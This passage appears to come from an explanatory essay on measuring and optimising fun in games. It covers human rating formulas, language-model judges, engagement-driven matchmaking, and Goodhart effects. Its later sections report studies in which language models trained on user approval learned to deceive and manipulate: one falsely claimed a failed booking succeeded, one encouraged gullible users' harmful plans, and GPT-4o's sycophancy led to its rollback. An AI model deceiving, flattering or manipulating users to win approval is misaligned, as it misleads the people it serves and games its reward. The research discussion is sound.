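The researchers use the simulated games to measure three features that might make a game fun. The first is balance. They measure how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn the simulated results into an ideal in which each player wins half the games and there are no draws. If a draw counts as halfway between a win and a loss, this distance is $|a - 0.5| + |b - 0.5|$, where $a$ and $b$ are the shares of games won by the first and second players.

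| First player wins | Draws | Second player wins | Distance from ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0% | 40% | 0.2 |
| 40% | 20% | 40% | 0.2 |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 1 |

A game that always ends in a draw is therefore as far from ideal as one that the first player always wins. By contrast, $R_{\text{close}}$ is highest for a draw, and so is $R_{\text{even}}$ if a draw counts as half a win.

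The reward for thinking is the share of games that the artificial beginner wins against an opponent that moves at random. This share is low if simple planning doesn't help. Length is the average number of moves in a game between two artificial beginners. The researchers expected people to like longer games up to a point, so they included both the length and its square.

Let $B$, $T$ and $L$ be balance, reward for thinking and length, each measured in standard deviations above or below the average game, with a higher $B$ for a more balanced game. The fitted formula is then

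$$\text{fun} \approx \text{constant} + 8.8\,B + 4.3\,T + 10.2\,L - 4.6\,L^2$$

Increasing balance by one standard deviation adds 8.8 points to the predicted rating. If $L^2$ is the square of the standardised length, predicted fun peaks at a length about 1.1 standard deviations above the average. Leaving out balance worsened the fit far more than leaving out either of the other features.

The formula explains some patterns in the ratings. On a ten-by-ten board, the first player wins easily if winning takes only two or three in a row. If it takes ten, hardly anyone can win and thinking barely helps. People gave their highest ratings on this board to games between these extremes. But their favourite of all the games used a five-by-five board on which three in a row loses, so the size of the board and the length of the line don't explain everything.

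### How good an R² of 0.57 is

The formula accounted for 57% of the variation in average rating between games ($R^2 = 0.57$). No model can predict the random part of the ratings, so Collins and colleagues estimated a ceiling by splitting the raters in half and checking how well one half's averages predicted the other's. The ceiling was 0.60, which suggests that the three features capture almost all of the predictable variation.

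But this ceiling is only rough. Each half had about ten ratings per game, so both sets of averages were noisy. A good formula adds no such noise, so it can do better than one half of the raters. When the researchers fitted the formula to half of the games and tested it on the other half, it reached about 0.62. There may be more left to explain than the gap between 0.57 and 0.60 suggests.

A formula that predicts a game's average rating exactly can still mislead a designer about most individual players. Ordinary noughts and crosses, for example, got an average rating of 51 with a standard deviation of almost 30, so many people's ratings were far from the average.

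### Why simulated beginners predicted better than experts

All three features depend on who is playing. Suppose the first player can force a win, but only by planning several moves ahead. In games between simulated experts, the first player wins nearly every time, so the game looks badly unbalanced. Simulated beginners miss the plan, so the game may look balanced, and it probably will be balanced for two real beginners too. Simulated players that move at random can't show whether thinking helps a player win.

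Collins and colleagues tested this by computing the same features with a simulated expert that looks about five moves ahead, and with random players. Both predicted people's fun ratings less well than the artificial beginner. The ranking was the same for another 238 people's predictions of the games' results, with an $R^2$ of 0.81 for the artificial beginner, 0.65 for the expert and 0.47 for random play.

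The researchers think that people judge a new game by quickly imagining a few rounds between players who try to win but don't look far ahead. The simulation also resembles real play. In a further experiment, 302 people played 41 of the games, including noughts and crosses, once each against one another. The artificial beginner accounted for 72% of the variation in results between games, and it predicted individual moves better than the expert or random players did.

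A program that designs games for beginners should therefore test those games on simulated beginners. Its predictions may stop holding as players learn, because a child who works out how to force a win will no longer find the game balanced. The formula also rates only a game's rules, so it could help a program choose the board and the number in a row needed to win, but it can't be used to choose an opponent's moves.

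### Expected fun and fun had

The 246 people rated how much fun they expected from games they had never played. To partially check these ratings, Collins and colleagues had some of the 302 players rate a game's fun after one match. The players' ratings were noisier. One half of the players predicted the other half's ratings with an $R^2$ of 0.49, compared with 0.69 among people who had only thought about the same games. Playing also changed judgements of fun more than judgements of who was likely to win. Game length mattered more in the players' ratings, while balance and the reward for thinking mattered less, although the noise makes this comparison uncertain.

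Even these ratings don't measure how much fun the match was, because the question was about the game in a new match against someone else. The match may still have influenced the answers. After an unbalanced game, winners tended to give somewhat higher ratings, though many losers also found their games fun.

A third group rated the games after watching recordings of other people's matches. They gave noughts and crosses an average of 78, compared with 51 from people who had only thought about it and 49 from those who had played it. Across all the games, ratings from the two halves of the watchers' group barely agreed ($R^2 = 0.07$). The researchers suspect that the watchers thought less about their answers because they didn't have to wait before giving them. If a one-minute wait can make that much difference, a reward model trained on such ratings may partly be learning the effects of the questionnaire's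 design.

The players' behaviour gives some reason to take expected fun seriously. During a match, either player could offer a draw, and opponents refused 59 of the 142 offers. They tended to refuse more often in games that other people had expected to be fun, even after the researchers accounted for the number of moves left and the chance of winning a 50-cent bonus.

### Language models as judges

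A language model can read a game's rules and rate the game in seconds, so a designer might use one in place of human raters. In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had language models rate the same 121 games. GPT-4, LLaMA 3.1 70B and DeepSeek v3 answered either with a number alone or after writing out their reasoning. The others, o1, o3, GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and two versions of Gemini 2.5, are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Each model rated every game about 20 times, to match the number of human ratings.

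When the models gave only a number, their fun ratings matched people's poorly. Reasoning before rating generally improved the match, but more advanced models didn't consistently match people's ratings better than less advanced ones.

The pattern was clearer when the models predicted who would win. From GPT-4 to o1 and o3, the predictions of OpenAI's models moved closer to both people's predictions and the results of perfect play. GPT-5's predictions were closer still to perfect play but further from people's. This resembles the comparison between simulated experts and beginners, since a model that can work out how the game should go is less useful for predicting what a beginner expects. The researchers could instruct o3 to answer more like a perfect player, but had more trouble getting GPT-5 to answer like a beginner.

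No such simple account fits the fun ratings. To look for an explanation, Collins and colleagues took the models whose reasoning they could read and used o3 to check which considerations those models had mentioned.

| Model | Mentions challenge | Mentions balance | Mentions length |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 97% | 48% | 53% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 56% | 68% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 96% | 72% | 71% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 100% | 86% | 91% |
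| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 75% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 86% | 78% |

Nearly every answer mentioned how challenging the game was, but the models differed in how often they considered balance, the feature that mattered most in the formula for human ratings. This may explain part of the uneven fit, but not all of it, because a model may mention balance and still misjudge it or give it too little weight.

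A model's average rating can also match people's average while the individual ratings differ. In one of the games that Collins and colleagues show in detail, people split into two groups, one expecting much more fun than the other. Most of the models missed the split, but GPT-5 didn't. A single game is little evidence about how often this happens, and removing the most unusual human ratings may have hidden other splits. But a designer choosing a game for one child needs to know which group the child is in, and a model that gives everyone the same middling score can't help with that.

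These models date from 2025, and newer ones may match human ratings better, but the results give no reason to assume that a model will do so just because it is stronger. The human ratings are also of expected fun, so a program trained with such a model as its judge would learn to make games that sound fun to someone reading the rules.

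## Using playing time, quitting and return visits as the measure

A company with millions of players can't ask all of them about every match, but its servers already record when people play, when they quit and whether they come back. This behaviour is generally called engagement. Recording it costs almost nothing, doesn't interrupt the game and covers people who would never fill in a questionnaire. It also gives the company enough data to detect effects far too small to show up in a test on 24 children.

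A reward for engagement is easy to write. If the aim is for players to return within $D$ days, it could be

$$R_{\text{return}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the player starts another match within } D \text{ days} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Players who score 0 have churned, either for good or only for a while. The score depends heavily on $D$. Someone who plays one match every Saturday counts as churned after every match if $D$ is one day, but never if $D$ is 14 days.

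### Activision's test in Call of Duty

Activision's *The Role of Skill in Matchmaking* (2024) describes how the publisher uses engagement to tune matchmaking (the choice of who plays whom) in its Call of Duty shooting games. Activision concedes that there is "no direct measure" for fun, so it looks at how long people keep playing, how often they quit during a match, how their matches turn out, and what they say in surveys.

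Call of Duty's matchmaking gives most weight to a good connection and a short wait, and skill is one of several other factors. In early 2024, Activision loosened the limits on differences in skill for half of the North American players of Modern Warfare III and kept the usual matchmaking for the other half. After a month, the company sorted players into ten equal groups by skill and compared the two halves within each group.

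| Measure | Effect of looser skill matching |
|---|---|
| Returning within 14 days | Fell for 90% of players, rose for the top 10% |
| Quitting during a match | Rose for 80% of players, fell for the top 10% |
| Kills per minute | Fell for the bottom 20–30%, rose for the top 10% |
| Team matches won by more than 30 points | Rose for everyone |

Some news reports mistook the share of players affected for the size of the effect. WN Hub's *More than 90% of Call of Duty players engage less frequently* (2024) said the number of returning players "decreased by 90%". A subheading in GamesIndustry.biz's *Over 90% of Call of Duty players play less without skills-based matchmaking* said the quit rate "rose by 80%". But Activision could have said that returns fell for 90% of players even if the share returning had dropped only from 70% to 69% in nine of the ten groups. Game Developer's *Deprioritizing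 skill-based matchmaking turned Call of Duty into the bad place* (2024) summed up the test as "Almost everyone hated it", although the published results cover only what players did, not how they felt.

Activision shows the sizes of these effects only in charts. It says the fall in returns may look small but would compound, because when the weakest players leave, the next weakest become the weakest and start leaving too. This is a prediction, since the test lasted only about a month. The company was also defending its own system, which many players dislike. Still, the test compared two halves of the same population over the same month, which is good evidence that looser matching made most players quit more often.

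Activision tried stricter skill matching as well. Quit rates fell for 90% of players, but the change affected the best players negatively, so the company didn't adopt it. A program rewarded only for reducing quitting would probably have adopted it.

### Choosing opponents to keep people playing

Activision calculates that even if every match were perfectly even, about 3% of players would lose five in a row by chance. Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues (2017), working with the publisher Electronic Arts (EA), asked in *EOMM* whether a matchmaking program could retain more players by taking their recent results into account. They called their method engagement optimized matchmaking. In one EA game, the share of players who stopped playing for at least seven days varied with their last three results.

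| Last three results, latest last | Stopped playing |
|---|---|
| Loss, loss, win | 2.6–2.7% |
| Draw, draw, draw | 2.6–2.7% |
| Win, win, win | 3.7% |
| Loss, win, loss | 4.6–4.7% |
| Win, win, loss | 4.9% |
| Loss, loss, loss | 5.1% |

The latest result seems to matter most. Players who had just lost after two wins left almost as often as those who had lost three times. But players with three wins left more often than those whose win had ended a losing streak. These averages compare different people, so they don't prove that winning or losing caused anyone to leave.

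The method has four steps:

1. Estimate each player's skill from past matches and use it to predict the result of every possible pairing. The researchers set the chance of a draw at 20%, because about a fifth of real matches were draws, however large the gap in skill.
2. Predict how likely each player is to churn after a win, a draw or a loss. This prediction uses the results, margins and timing of the player's last ten matches, and how often they have played recently.
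3. Calculate the combined risk for every possible pair.
4. Divide everyone who is waiting into pairs so that the total risk is as low as possible.

If $P(o)$ is the probability of result $o$, and $c_i(o)$ is the chance that player $i$ churns after it, the combined risk in step 3 is

$$\text{risk}(i,j) = \sum_o P(o)\,\big[c_i(o) + c_j(o)\big]$$

Suppose four people are waiting for a match. Two are strong players who have each lost their last two matches, and two are weaker players who have each won their last two. A strong player beats a weaker one 80% of the time, players of equal strength have an even chance, and there are no draws. The churn rates in EA's table give these risks of quitting, using a rate of 2.7% for a player who wins after two losses.

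| Pairing | Risk for each strong player | Risk for each weaker player | Total for all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equals play each other | 3.90% | 4.30% | 16.4% |
| Strong players play weaker ones | 3.18% | 4.66% | 15.7% |

The program chooses the uneven matches because they reduce the strong players' risk of leaving by twice as much as they increase the weaker players' risk. Somebody has to lose each match, and the program assigns the losses to the players least likely to leave because of them.

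The method works only because players with different histories react differently to the same result. Every match produces either one win and one loss or two draws, and in EA's data the share of draws hardly depended on skill. If everyone reacted to a result in the same way, the total risk of quitting would be the same no matter who played whom.

Chen and colleagues tested the method in a simulation based on 36.9 million matches between 1.68 million players. They counted players as having churned if they didn't play another match within eight hours. The table shows how many players stayed after one round of matches, averaged over 10,000 rounds.

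| Players waiting | Skill matching | Random pairing | Engagement matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.5 | 51.8 | 51.9 |
| 200 | 104.0 | 104.0 | 104.2 |
| 300 | 156.1 | 156.1 | 157.5 |
| 400 | 207.4 | 207.1 | 209.4 |
| 500 | 259.2 | 259.7 | 261.2 |

Chen and colleagues report that their method retained an average of 0.7% more players per round than skill matching, but that figure excludes the smallest of the five pools, where the method retained 1.2% fewer. Including that pool lowers the average gain to about 0.3%. The researchers also simulated the worst pairings they could find, which retained only 1% to 2% fewer players than the best. In this model, then, people stop playing for eight hours mostly for reasons unrelated to their opponent.

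The simulation used the same churn model to choose the pairings and to decide which players quit. If the model was wrong about how people react to a loss, the simulated players reacted in the same unrealistic way, so the test couldn't have revealed the mistake.

### Planning several matches ahead

A pairing that keeps people playing today may leave the wrong mix of players for tomorrow. Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei (2022), in *Matchmaking Strategies for Maximizing Player Engagement in Video Games*, therefore plan over many rounds. If $N_t$ people are still playing in round $t$, their program maximises

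$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1} N_t$$

where $\gamma$ is again a discount factor.

In the simplest version of the model, strong players always beat weak ones, equally skilled players have an even chance of winning, and everyone quits after two losses in a row. When players are matched by skill, one who has just won plays an average of five more matches before the loss that makes them quit, and one who has just lost plays three.

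Suppose two strong players have just lost and two weak players have just won. If equals play each other, the strong players can expect to play three matches each without quitting and the weak players five, for a total of 16. If each strong player meets a weak one instead, nobody quits in this round. Even if skill matching resumes afterwards, the strong players can then expect six matches each instead of three, and the weak players four instead of five, which raises the total to 20.

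The best policy in this model makes as many pairings as possible between weak players who can lose once without quitting and strong players who can't. If there are too many weak players, it sometimes also gives strong opponents to weak players who are at risk of quitting.

The researchers then fitted a more realistic model to games from Lichess. INFORMS's *Smarter Matchmaking—Not Just Equal Skill—Could Keep Millions More Gamers Playing* (2026), a press release from the journal's publisher, reports a dataset of 5.4 million matches and a gain of 4% to 6% over skill matching. The gain was calculated using the model, which learned from real games how people respond to winning and losing, but nobody used the new pairings on Lichess.

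Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei also correct the EA paper's suggestion that a gain of 0.7% a round would compound to 15% after twenty rounds. Everyone in the model eventually quits, so total engagement is finite under any policy and the gain can't keep compounding.

Neither method is designed for large teams, in which a player's role also matters. In *EnMatch*, Wang, Liu and colleagues describe a reinforcement-learning system they built to match players in team games at the Chinese company NetEase. The state is the pool of people waiting, and an action selects the players for two teams. The reward is the sum of those players' engagement, as predicted by a neural network. They say they have deployed the system in two games. The system clearly uses engagement as a reward function, although its agent chooses the opponents and doesn't play.

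### Why looser matching failed when planned mismatches looked better

Activision lost players when it made matches less even, while the Lichess model predicts that less even matches would keep more players. These results are compatible because Activision didn't choose which mismatches to allow in its test. Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei also calculated the effect of random pairing on Lichess. The table compares random pairing with the best pairing, using skill matching as the baseline.

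| Earlier matches that affect quitting | Random pairing | Best pairing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.1% | +4.3% |
| 2 | −4.2% | +5.9% |
| 3 | −6.2% | +6.6% |

Random pairing repeatedly puts weak players against opponents they can't beat, including when they are one loss from quitting. The best policy in the simple model gives losses first to weak players who can lose again without quitting. Activision's test moved Call of Duty some way towards random pairing, so the model would also have predicted a fall in engagement. The EA simulation showed little difference between random and skill matching, perhaps because it covered only one round at a time, too short for losing streaks to build up.

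*Match experiences affect interest* reports a result that seems to contradict Activision's. It examined 42 days of records from the online game Everybody's Marble, covering about six million matches and more than 262,000 players. The analysis controlled for lasting differences between players and for changes that affected everyone at the same time. Players were more likely to leave after meeting much stronger opponents, and weaker opponents reduced churn more than equal ones did.

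In a Call of Duty test, the best players met weaker opponents and came back more often. But whenever one player gets a weaker opponent, that opponent gets a stronger one. A way of matching players that keeps one person playing can therefore drive people away when a company uses it for everyone.

A company can avoid that trade-off by using computer-controlled opponents, or bots, because losing doesn't discourage a bot. INFORMS notes that many games already use bots to help keep people engaged. A bot that loses to someone on a losing streak is much like the adult who lets the child make a double capture, except that the adult isn't trying to keep the child playing.

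When choosing a pairing, both the EA and Lichess models treat a narrow defeat the same as a rout. EA's model uses the margins of a player's past matches but treats the next match only as a win, a draw or a loss, and the Lichess model counts only wins and losses. Activision found that routs became more common for everyone in its test, and it says players report less fun in them. If routs also make people leave, the real gain from planned mismatches would be smaller than the Lichess model predicts.

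### Leaving happy and staying unhappy

Suppose a child gets a king after half an hour of draughts, runs off to tell a parent, and doesn't ask for another game until the following weekend. An adult would probably think the game went well. But a program rewarded for minutes played would earn more from an endless endgame in which two kings chase each other around the board.

Several sets of records suggest that winning can also lead people to stop playing. *Streaks and Coping* analysed 597,680 matches by top players of *League of Legends*, a team game similar to Dota 2, and found that players took longer breaks after both winning and losing streaks. In EA's data, people left more often after three wins than after two losses followed by a win. In Everybody's Marble, frequent wins were associated with more churn, even though weaker opponents reduced it. Some of these winners may have been bored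 and others pleased with themselves, but the records look the same in both cases.

Many people stop playing for reasons unrelated to the game. *Motivational Profiling of League of Legends Players* cites research by Tyack and colleagues, who found that players of games of this type often quit because they had stopped having fun, but that most who left for good did so for unrelated reasons. *Motivational strategies and approaches for single and multi-player exergames* lists a lack of time and the novelty of another game among the causes. A measure based on quitting would count a child who stops playing draughts because school has started again as a failure for the program.

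The opposite error, in which a program can earn a high reward from people who aren't enjoying themselves, is more worrying. The World Health Organization recognises gaming disorder, in which people lose control over how much they play and continue despite the harm. A small minority of players have it, but they may play for many hours. A reward based on playing time would count each of those hours as a success and give the program no reason to help such a player stop.

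Habit can have a similar but milder effect. If a game offers a daily bonus and resets it when the player misses a day, some people will log in mainly to avoid losing it. Each visit counts for the full $R_{\text{return}}$ even if the player finds it a chore.

*Motivational Profiling of League of Legends Players* reports that games like League of Legends have been extremely popular for years, but that their players feel more frustration and less autonomy than players of other kinds of game. So a game can keep its players while scoring badly on measures that many researchers take as signs of a good experience. The finding doesn't show that these players have less fun, since frustration can be part of what makes a game worth playing.

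Other kinds of activity are just as ambiguous. Wang, Liu and colleagues used chat messages and the positive and negative votes teammates gave one another as signs of engagement. Among 10,000 winning and 10,000 losing teams of similar skill, the losers sent 79% more messages but gave their teammates 43% fewer positive votes and 47% more negative ones. A program rewarded for chat could therefore learn to make teams lose.

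Many games earn their income from subscriptions and small purchases, which widens the gap between engagement and enjoyment. Chen and colleagues note that a company could replace churn in their method with another target, such as playing time or spending. If the target were spending, the program would choose opponents who make a player more likely to buy something, perhaps one with a better weapon that is for sale. *Matchmaking Strategies for Maximizing Player Engagement in Video Games* finds that letting people pay for an advantage can increase engagement when most players are weak, because it changes the distribution of skill. Higher engagement doesn't mean that players enjoy being pressed to pay.

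Companies can also adjust a game to stop people from leaving. Columbia Business School's *Easier Games More Revenue* describes a 12-week experiment with more than 300,000 players of a mobile puzzle game. When the company predicted that someone in the test group was likely to stop, it gave them easier puzzles, for example by putting more pieces of the same colour on the board. Some of those players may have been stuck and glad of the help, but others may have had enough, and for them playing longer wouldn't mean more fun.

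### Whether quitting tracks fun

Activision responds to this kind of criticism by citing player surveys. It reports a "strong negative correlation" between quit rates and reported fun, and says that fewer hours of play also go along with less reported fun. This is a reasonable defence, especially for quitting during a match, because someone who leaves halfway through has given up on a game they chose to play. It is weaker for return visits, since a player who stays away for two weeks may be on holiday.

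However, Activision doesn't say how strong the correlation is. It also didn't publish survey ratings from its 2024 test, which would have shown directly whether reported fun fell when quit rates rose.

More recent figures cover both quitting and players' ratings of fun. Black Ops 7, another Call of Duty game, used looser skill matching until a new system arrived on 23 July 2026, according to PlayCentral's *Black Ops 7 bekommt neues Matchmaking ab Season 05* (2026). PCGamesN's *Modern Warfare 4 reopens the skill-based matchmaking can of worms* reports figures from Infinity Ward, the studio making the next game in the series. Under the looser system, 80% of players had quit rates 32.7% higher and gave 59.2% more "not fun" ratings. After the change, quit rates fell in every skill group, and by 41% for more than half of players.

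Quitting and reported fun moved in the direction we would expect from Activision's reply. But the studio was justifying a decision that many players opposed, and it is unclear from PCGamesN's account what the higher rates were compared with. The new system also changed several things at once, including team balancing and how quickly it replaced people who left. The best players quit less after July despite facing tougher opponents, whereas stricter skill matching had affected them badly in the earlier test, so something other than skill matching may have contributed to the improvement.

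Even when churn correlates with fun, reducing it may not make a game more enjoyable. In *How to Properly Use AI to Optimize Game Matchmaking Systems?*, the matchmaking practitioner linxiagong observed that certain patterns of wins and losses could increase the number of people who played again the same day, but discusses this under the heading "Mis-modeling user satisfaction". If a company arranges an easy win to bring someone back, it needs to ask that person whether the extra match was fun, because the return visit alone doesn't show that they enjoyed it.

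## What goes wrong when a measure of fun is optimised hard

Every measure of fun, whether a formula, a child's answer or a return visit, is partly wrong. How much the errors matter depends on how hard a program searches for a high score.

Suppose a designer has 100 candidate opponents for the child, measures how much fun each one is, and keeps the one with the highest score. The measured score is

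$$U = V + X$$

where $V$ is the true fun and $X$ is the error. Suppose also that both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the error has nothing to do with the fun. The designer sees only $U$, which has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The best of 100 draws from a bell curve lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the winner's measured score averages about 3.5.

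The winner's true fun is lower, because a high score is partly good luck. For bell curves with variances $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_X^2$,

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_X^2}\,u$$

The fraction here is one half, so the winner's true fun averages about 1.8. With 10,000 candidates, the winner averages about 5.4 on the measure and 2.7 in true fun.

This is the mildest form of Goodhart's law. As the search grows, the score overstates the fun by more, but the fun still rises. Searching harder is an inefficient way to raise it, though. The larger search takes 10,000 measurements and raises the winner's true fun by 0.9. Measuring each of the original 100 candidates four times, with independent errors, and averaging the results would raise it from 1.8 to 2.2 with only 400 measurements.

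### Rare errors that are very large

Suppose one candidate in a thousand also triggers a measurement fault that adds 20 points to its score, no matter how dull it is.

| Candidates | Winner's true fun without the fault | Winner's true fun with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1.1 |

A set of 100 candidates usually contains none with the fault, but a set of 10,000 contains about ten, and one of those ten scores highest. The designer has in effect chosen from only those ten, and would have done better with the smaller search.

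If every fault were worth 20 points, a big enough search would help again, because the designer could choose among thousands of faulty candidates. But if there is always a rarer fault worth more points, the search keeps finding such faults. Statisticians call such errors heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that when errors are heavy-tailed, raising the required score can make the average fun of the candidates that reach it fall back to that of a candidate picked at random. Their proof assumes that the errors are independent of fun and have a sufficiently heavier tail than fun does. With light-tailed errors, under similar conditions, average fun rises without limit as long as fun itself has no upper limit.

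Whether a high score indicates fun depends on the tail of the error distribution. Suppose a candidate's score is its fun plus an error. If both follow standard bell curves, a score of 10 most likely comes from 5 of each. Now suppose fun keeps its bell curve, but the chance of an error larger than $x$ is $1/x^3$. The error alone then exceeds 10 once in a thousand candidates, while fun and error both exceed 5 only about twice in a billion. Nearly every candidate that scores 10 does so because of error, and its fun is about average.

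Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models for language. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. Nobody seems to have run this check on a model of fun, but the result may depend on the type of measure. A rating from 1 to 5 limits the size of any error, while playing time can contain an enormous error if somebody leaves the game running overnight.

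### An agent that looks for the faults

In these examples the candidates existed before anyone measured them, so the errors were a matter of luck. A learning agent produces its own candidates, and if play that exploits a flaw in the measure scores well, the agent's next batch of games contains more of it. OpenAI's boat could learn its circuit of the lagoon in steps, and Sony's racing agents kept finding collisions that the fault rules missed.

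The encouraging result for light-tailed errors is therefore less reassuring than it seems, because it assumes that error is independent of fun, and Kwa and colleagues say that this assumption seems to fail in practice. A rating scale with a maximum doesn't solve the problem either. On a scale from 1 to 5, a faulty model can overrate a game by at most four points, but an agent that gets a 5 from it in every game still benefits from the error every time.

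Even a small bias can grow in this way. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse it for language models, but the formula applies to any agent that starts from a base policy $\pi_0$ and pays a penalty for departing from it. If $y$ is a complete game and $r(y)$ its predicted score, the best policy is

$$\pi_\beta(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}$$

where a larger $\beta$ means harder optimisation. Suppose the base program makes an obvious gift of a piece in 10% of its draughts games, and 55 children in 100 prefer a game with a gift. In the Bradley–Terry model, that gives such games a score 0.2 higher. If nothing else affects the score, the share of games with a gift changes as follows:

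| $\beta$ | Games with a gift |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 45% |
| 20 | 86% |

The reward model is correct about the children as a group, since a small majority does like gifts. But the program responds to this slight preference by giving gifts in nearly every game.

### Players who want different things

The other 45 children preferred the game without a gift, but they now get a gift in 86% of their games too. Hard optimisation removes the variety. When the program optimised only lightly, it played a mixture of games, and each child sometimes got the kind they liked.

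The program can also settle on a setting that is nobody's favourite. Suppose one child has most fun when the adult starts with 6 pieces and another when the adult starts with all 12. Each child's fun is 10 minus half the square of the distance from their favourite number. The highest average comes from 9 pieces, which gives both children 5.5. Starting with 6 would give one child 10 and the other −8. If the children play separately, the program could use each child's favourite number and give both 10 points of fun, but it chooses 9 because its reward doesn't distinguish between them.

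### Fun that fades

Even a perfect model of what one child enjoys goes out of date. Suppose the child's fun from setting up a certain double capture is 10 the first time and falls by a fifth with each repetition, while an ordinary good game is always worth 6. By the fourth repetition the capture is worth about 4, but a model trained on the first game still predicts 10. A program that relies on the model will still offer the same capture in the twentieth game, when it is worth about 0.1.

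The child's growing skill moves the target too. Most of the experiments on enjoyment were too short to show how fast either change happens.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) provides a formal model for such cases. It replaces the usual reward function $R$ with a family $R_\theta$, where $\theta$ describes what the person currently wants and can change during play. The same move can then have a different value for a child at the end of a month than at the start. If the program's moves affect $\theta$, a designer also has to decide which of the child's wishes count. A program that gives a child easy wins for a month may leave the child wanting nothing else. It did well by the child's new standards, but might have done badly by the standards the child had a month earlier, when they were looking forward to harder games.

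### Believing in the contest

Some of the fun depends on what the player believes about the opponent, such as whether it is a person. Denisova and Cairns (2015), in *The Placebo Effect in Digital Games*, told some players that a game had an AI that adapted to them. The game had no such feature, but those players reported feeling more immersed. Denisova and Cairns (2019) note that when an adaptation is complex, players may be unable to tell from their own experience whether it exists.

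These results suggest that, if anything, the players liked the idea of an opponent that adjusts to them. Believing that the opponent let them win is different, and Suits's account of obstacles gives a reason to expect that belief to reduce their enjoyment.

Suppose a comeback adds 3 points of fun if the child thinks they earned it and takes away 2 if they think the program arranged it. Suppose also that the child's chance of suspecting the program equals $f$, the share of games with an arranged comeback. The average gain per game is

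$$f\,[3(1-f) - 2f] = 3f - 5f^2$$

which peaks at 0.45 when the program arranges a comeback in 30% of games. If it arranges one every time, the child loses 2 points per game. A reward model trained while comebacks were rare would have learned that each one is worth almost 3, so it would recommend one in every game. As with the staged games that score so well for surprise, the model was accurate only while the program wasn't acting on it.

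If the child enjoys arranged comebacks more when they are harder to detect, a program that keeps learning might learn to hide them better. It would then be raising its reward by influencing what the child believes.

### Training on users' approval

A program can also influence the player's rating directly. It could ask for a rating just after the child has captured a piece, or praise a mediocre move before asking. The best evidence that agents learn such tactics comes from language models, which many companies train partly on people's ratings of their answers.

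Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on approval from simulated users. They repeatedly retrained it on its conversations with these users, using thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from other language models. At first, almost all of its answers were unproblematic. In one test, a user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to say that the booking had gone through or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.

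In another test, simulated users told the model about something harmful they wanted to do, such as taking drugs. Most rewarded sound advice, but the researchers made some gullible and grateful for encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while still advising the rest properly. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original. Because the researchers built in the gullibility, the experiment shows what training does with such users but doesn't measure how common they are.

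OpenAI ran into a milder version of this problem with real users. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. It began withdrawing the update three days after the release was complete because the new model flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Users in a small trial had seemed to like the new model.

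In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how flattery affects people. Eight hundred participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either took their side or didn't. Those with the flattering model rated its answers 9% higher and were more willing to use it again. They were also more convinced they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship.

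### What newer results add

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for signs that it might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe signs got a thumbs-up more often than average. We would expect this if approval rewards the wrong thing, but people who rate conversations may not be typical.

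Training on preferences may be only a small part of the cause of flattery. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three tests to measure flattery at each stage of training in three open models. Before any training on preferences, the models' scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. That training raised flattery in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The models seem to have learned most of their flattery from the text and example answers they were trained to imitate.

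People also differ in how much they prefer agreeable answers. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked at three large collections of human choices between answers. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one in all three, but by only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. When a user made an invalid moral claim, people in one collection favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while those in another slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

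These findings are compatible with those of Williams and colleagues, who kept retraining a model on the reactions of users who rewarded bad answers, whereas Yang and colleagues studied ordinary training recipes. As the formula for gifts shows, a weak preference that has little effect under light optimisation can have a large effect under heavy optimisation. Shapira and colleagues found in computer experiments that reward models often scored agreement higher, and that this changed behaviour in every setup they tried.

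### How far the comparison with games holds

A program that only plays draughts has far fewer ways to gain approval than a chatbot. It can give pieces away, but it can't tell a child that a losing move was brilliant. Approval is also a better measure of a game than of advice. People can approve of advice that is bad for them, because advice is supposed to be true or useful as well as pleasant. If a child says a game was fun and means it, the program has done most of what the designer wanted.

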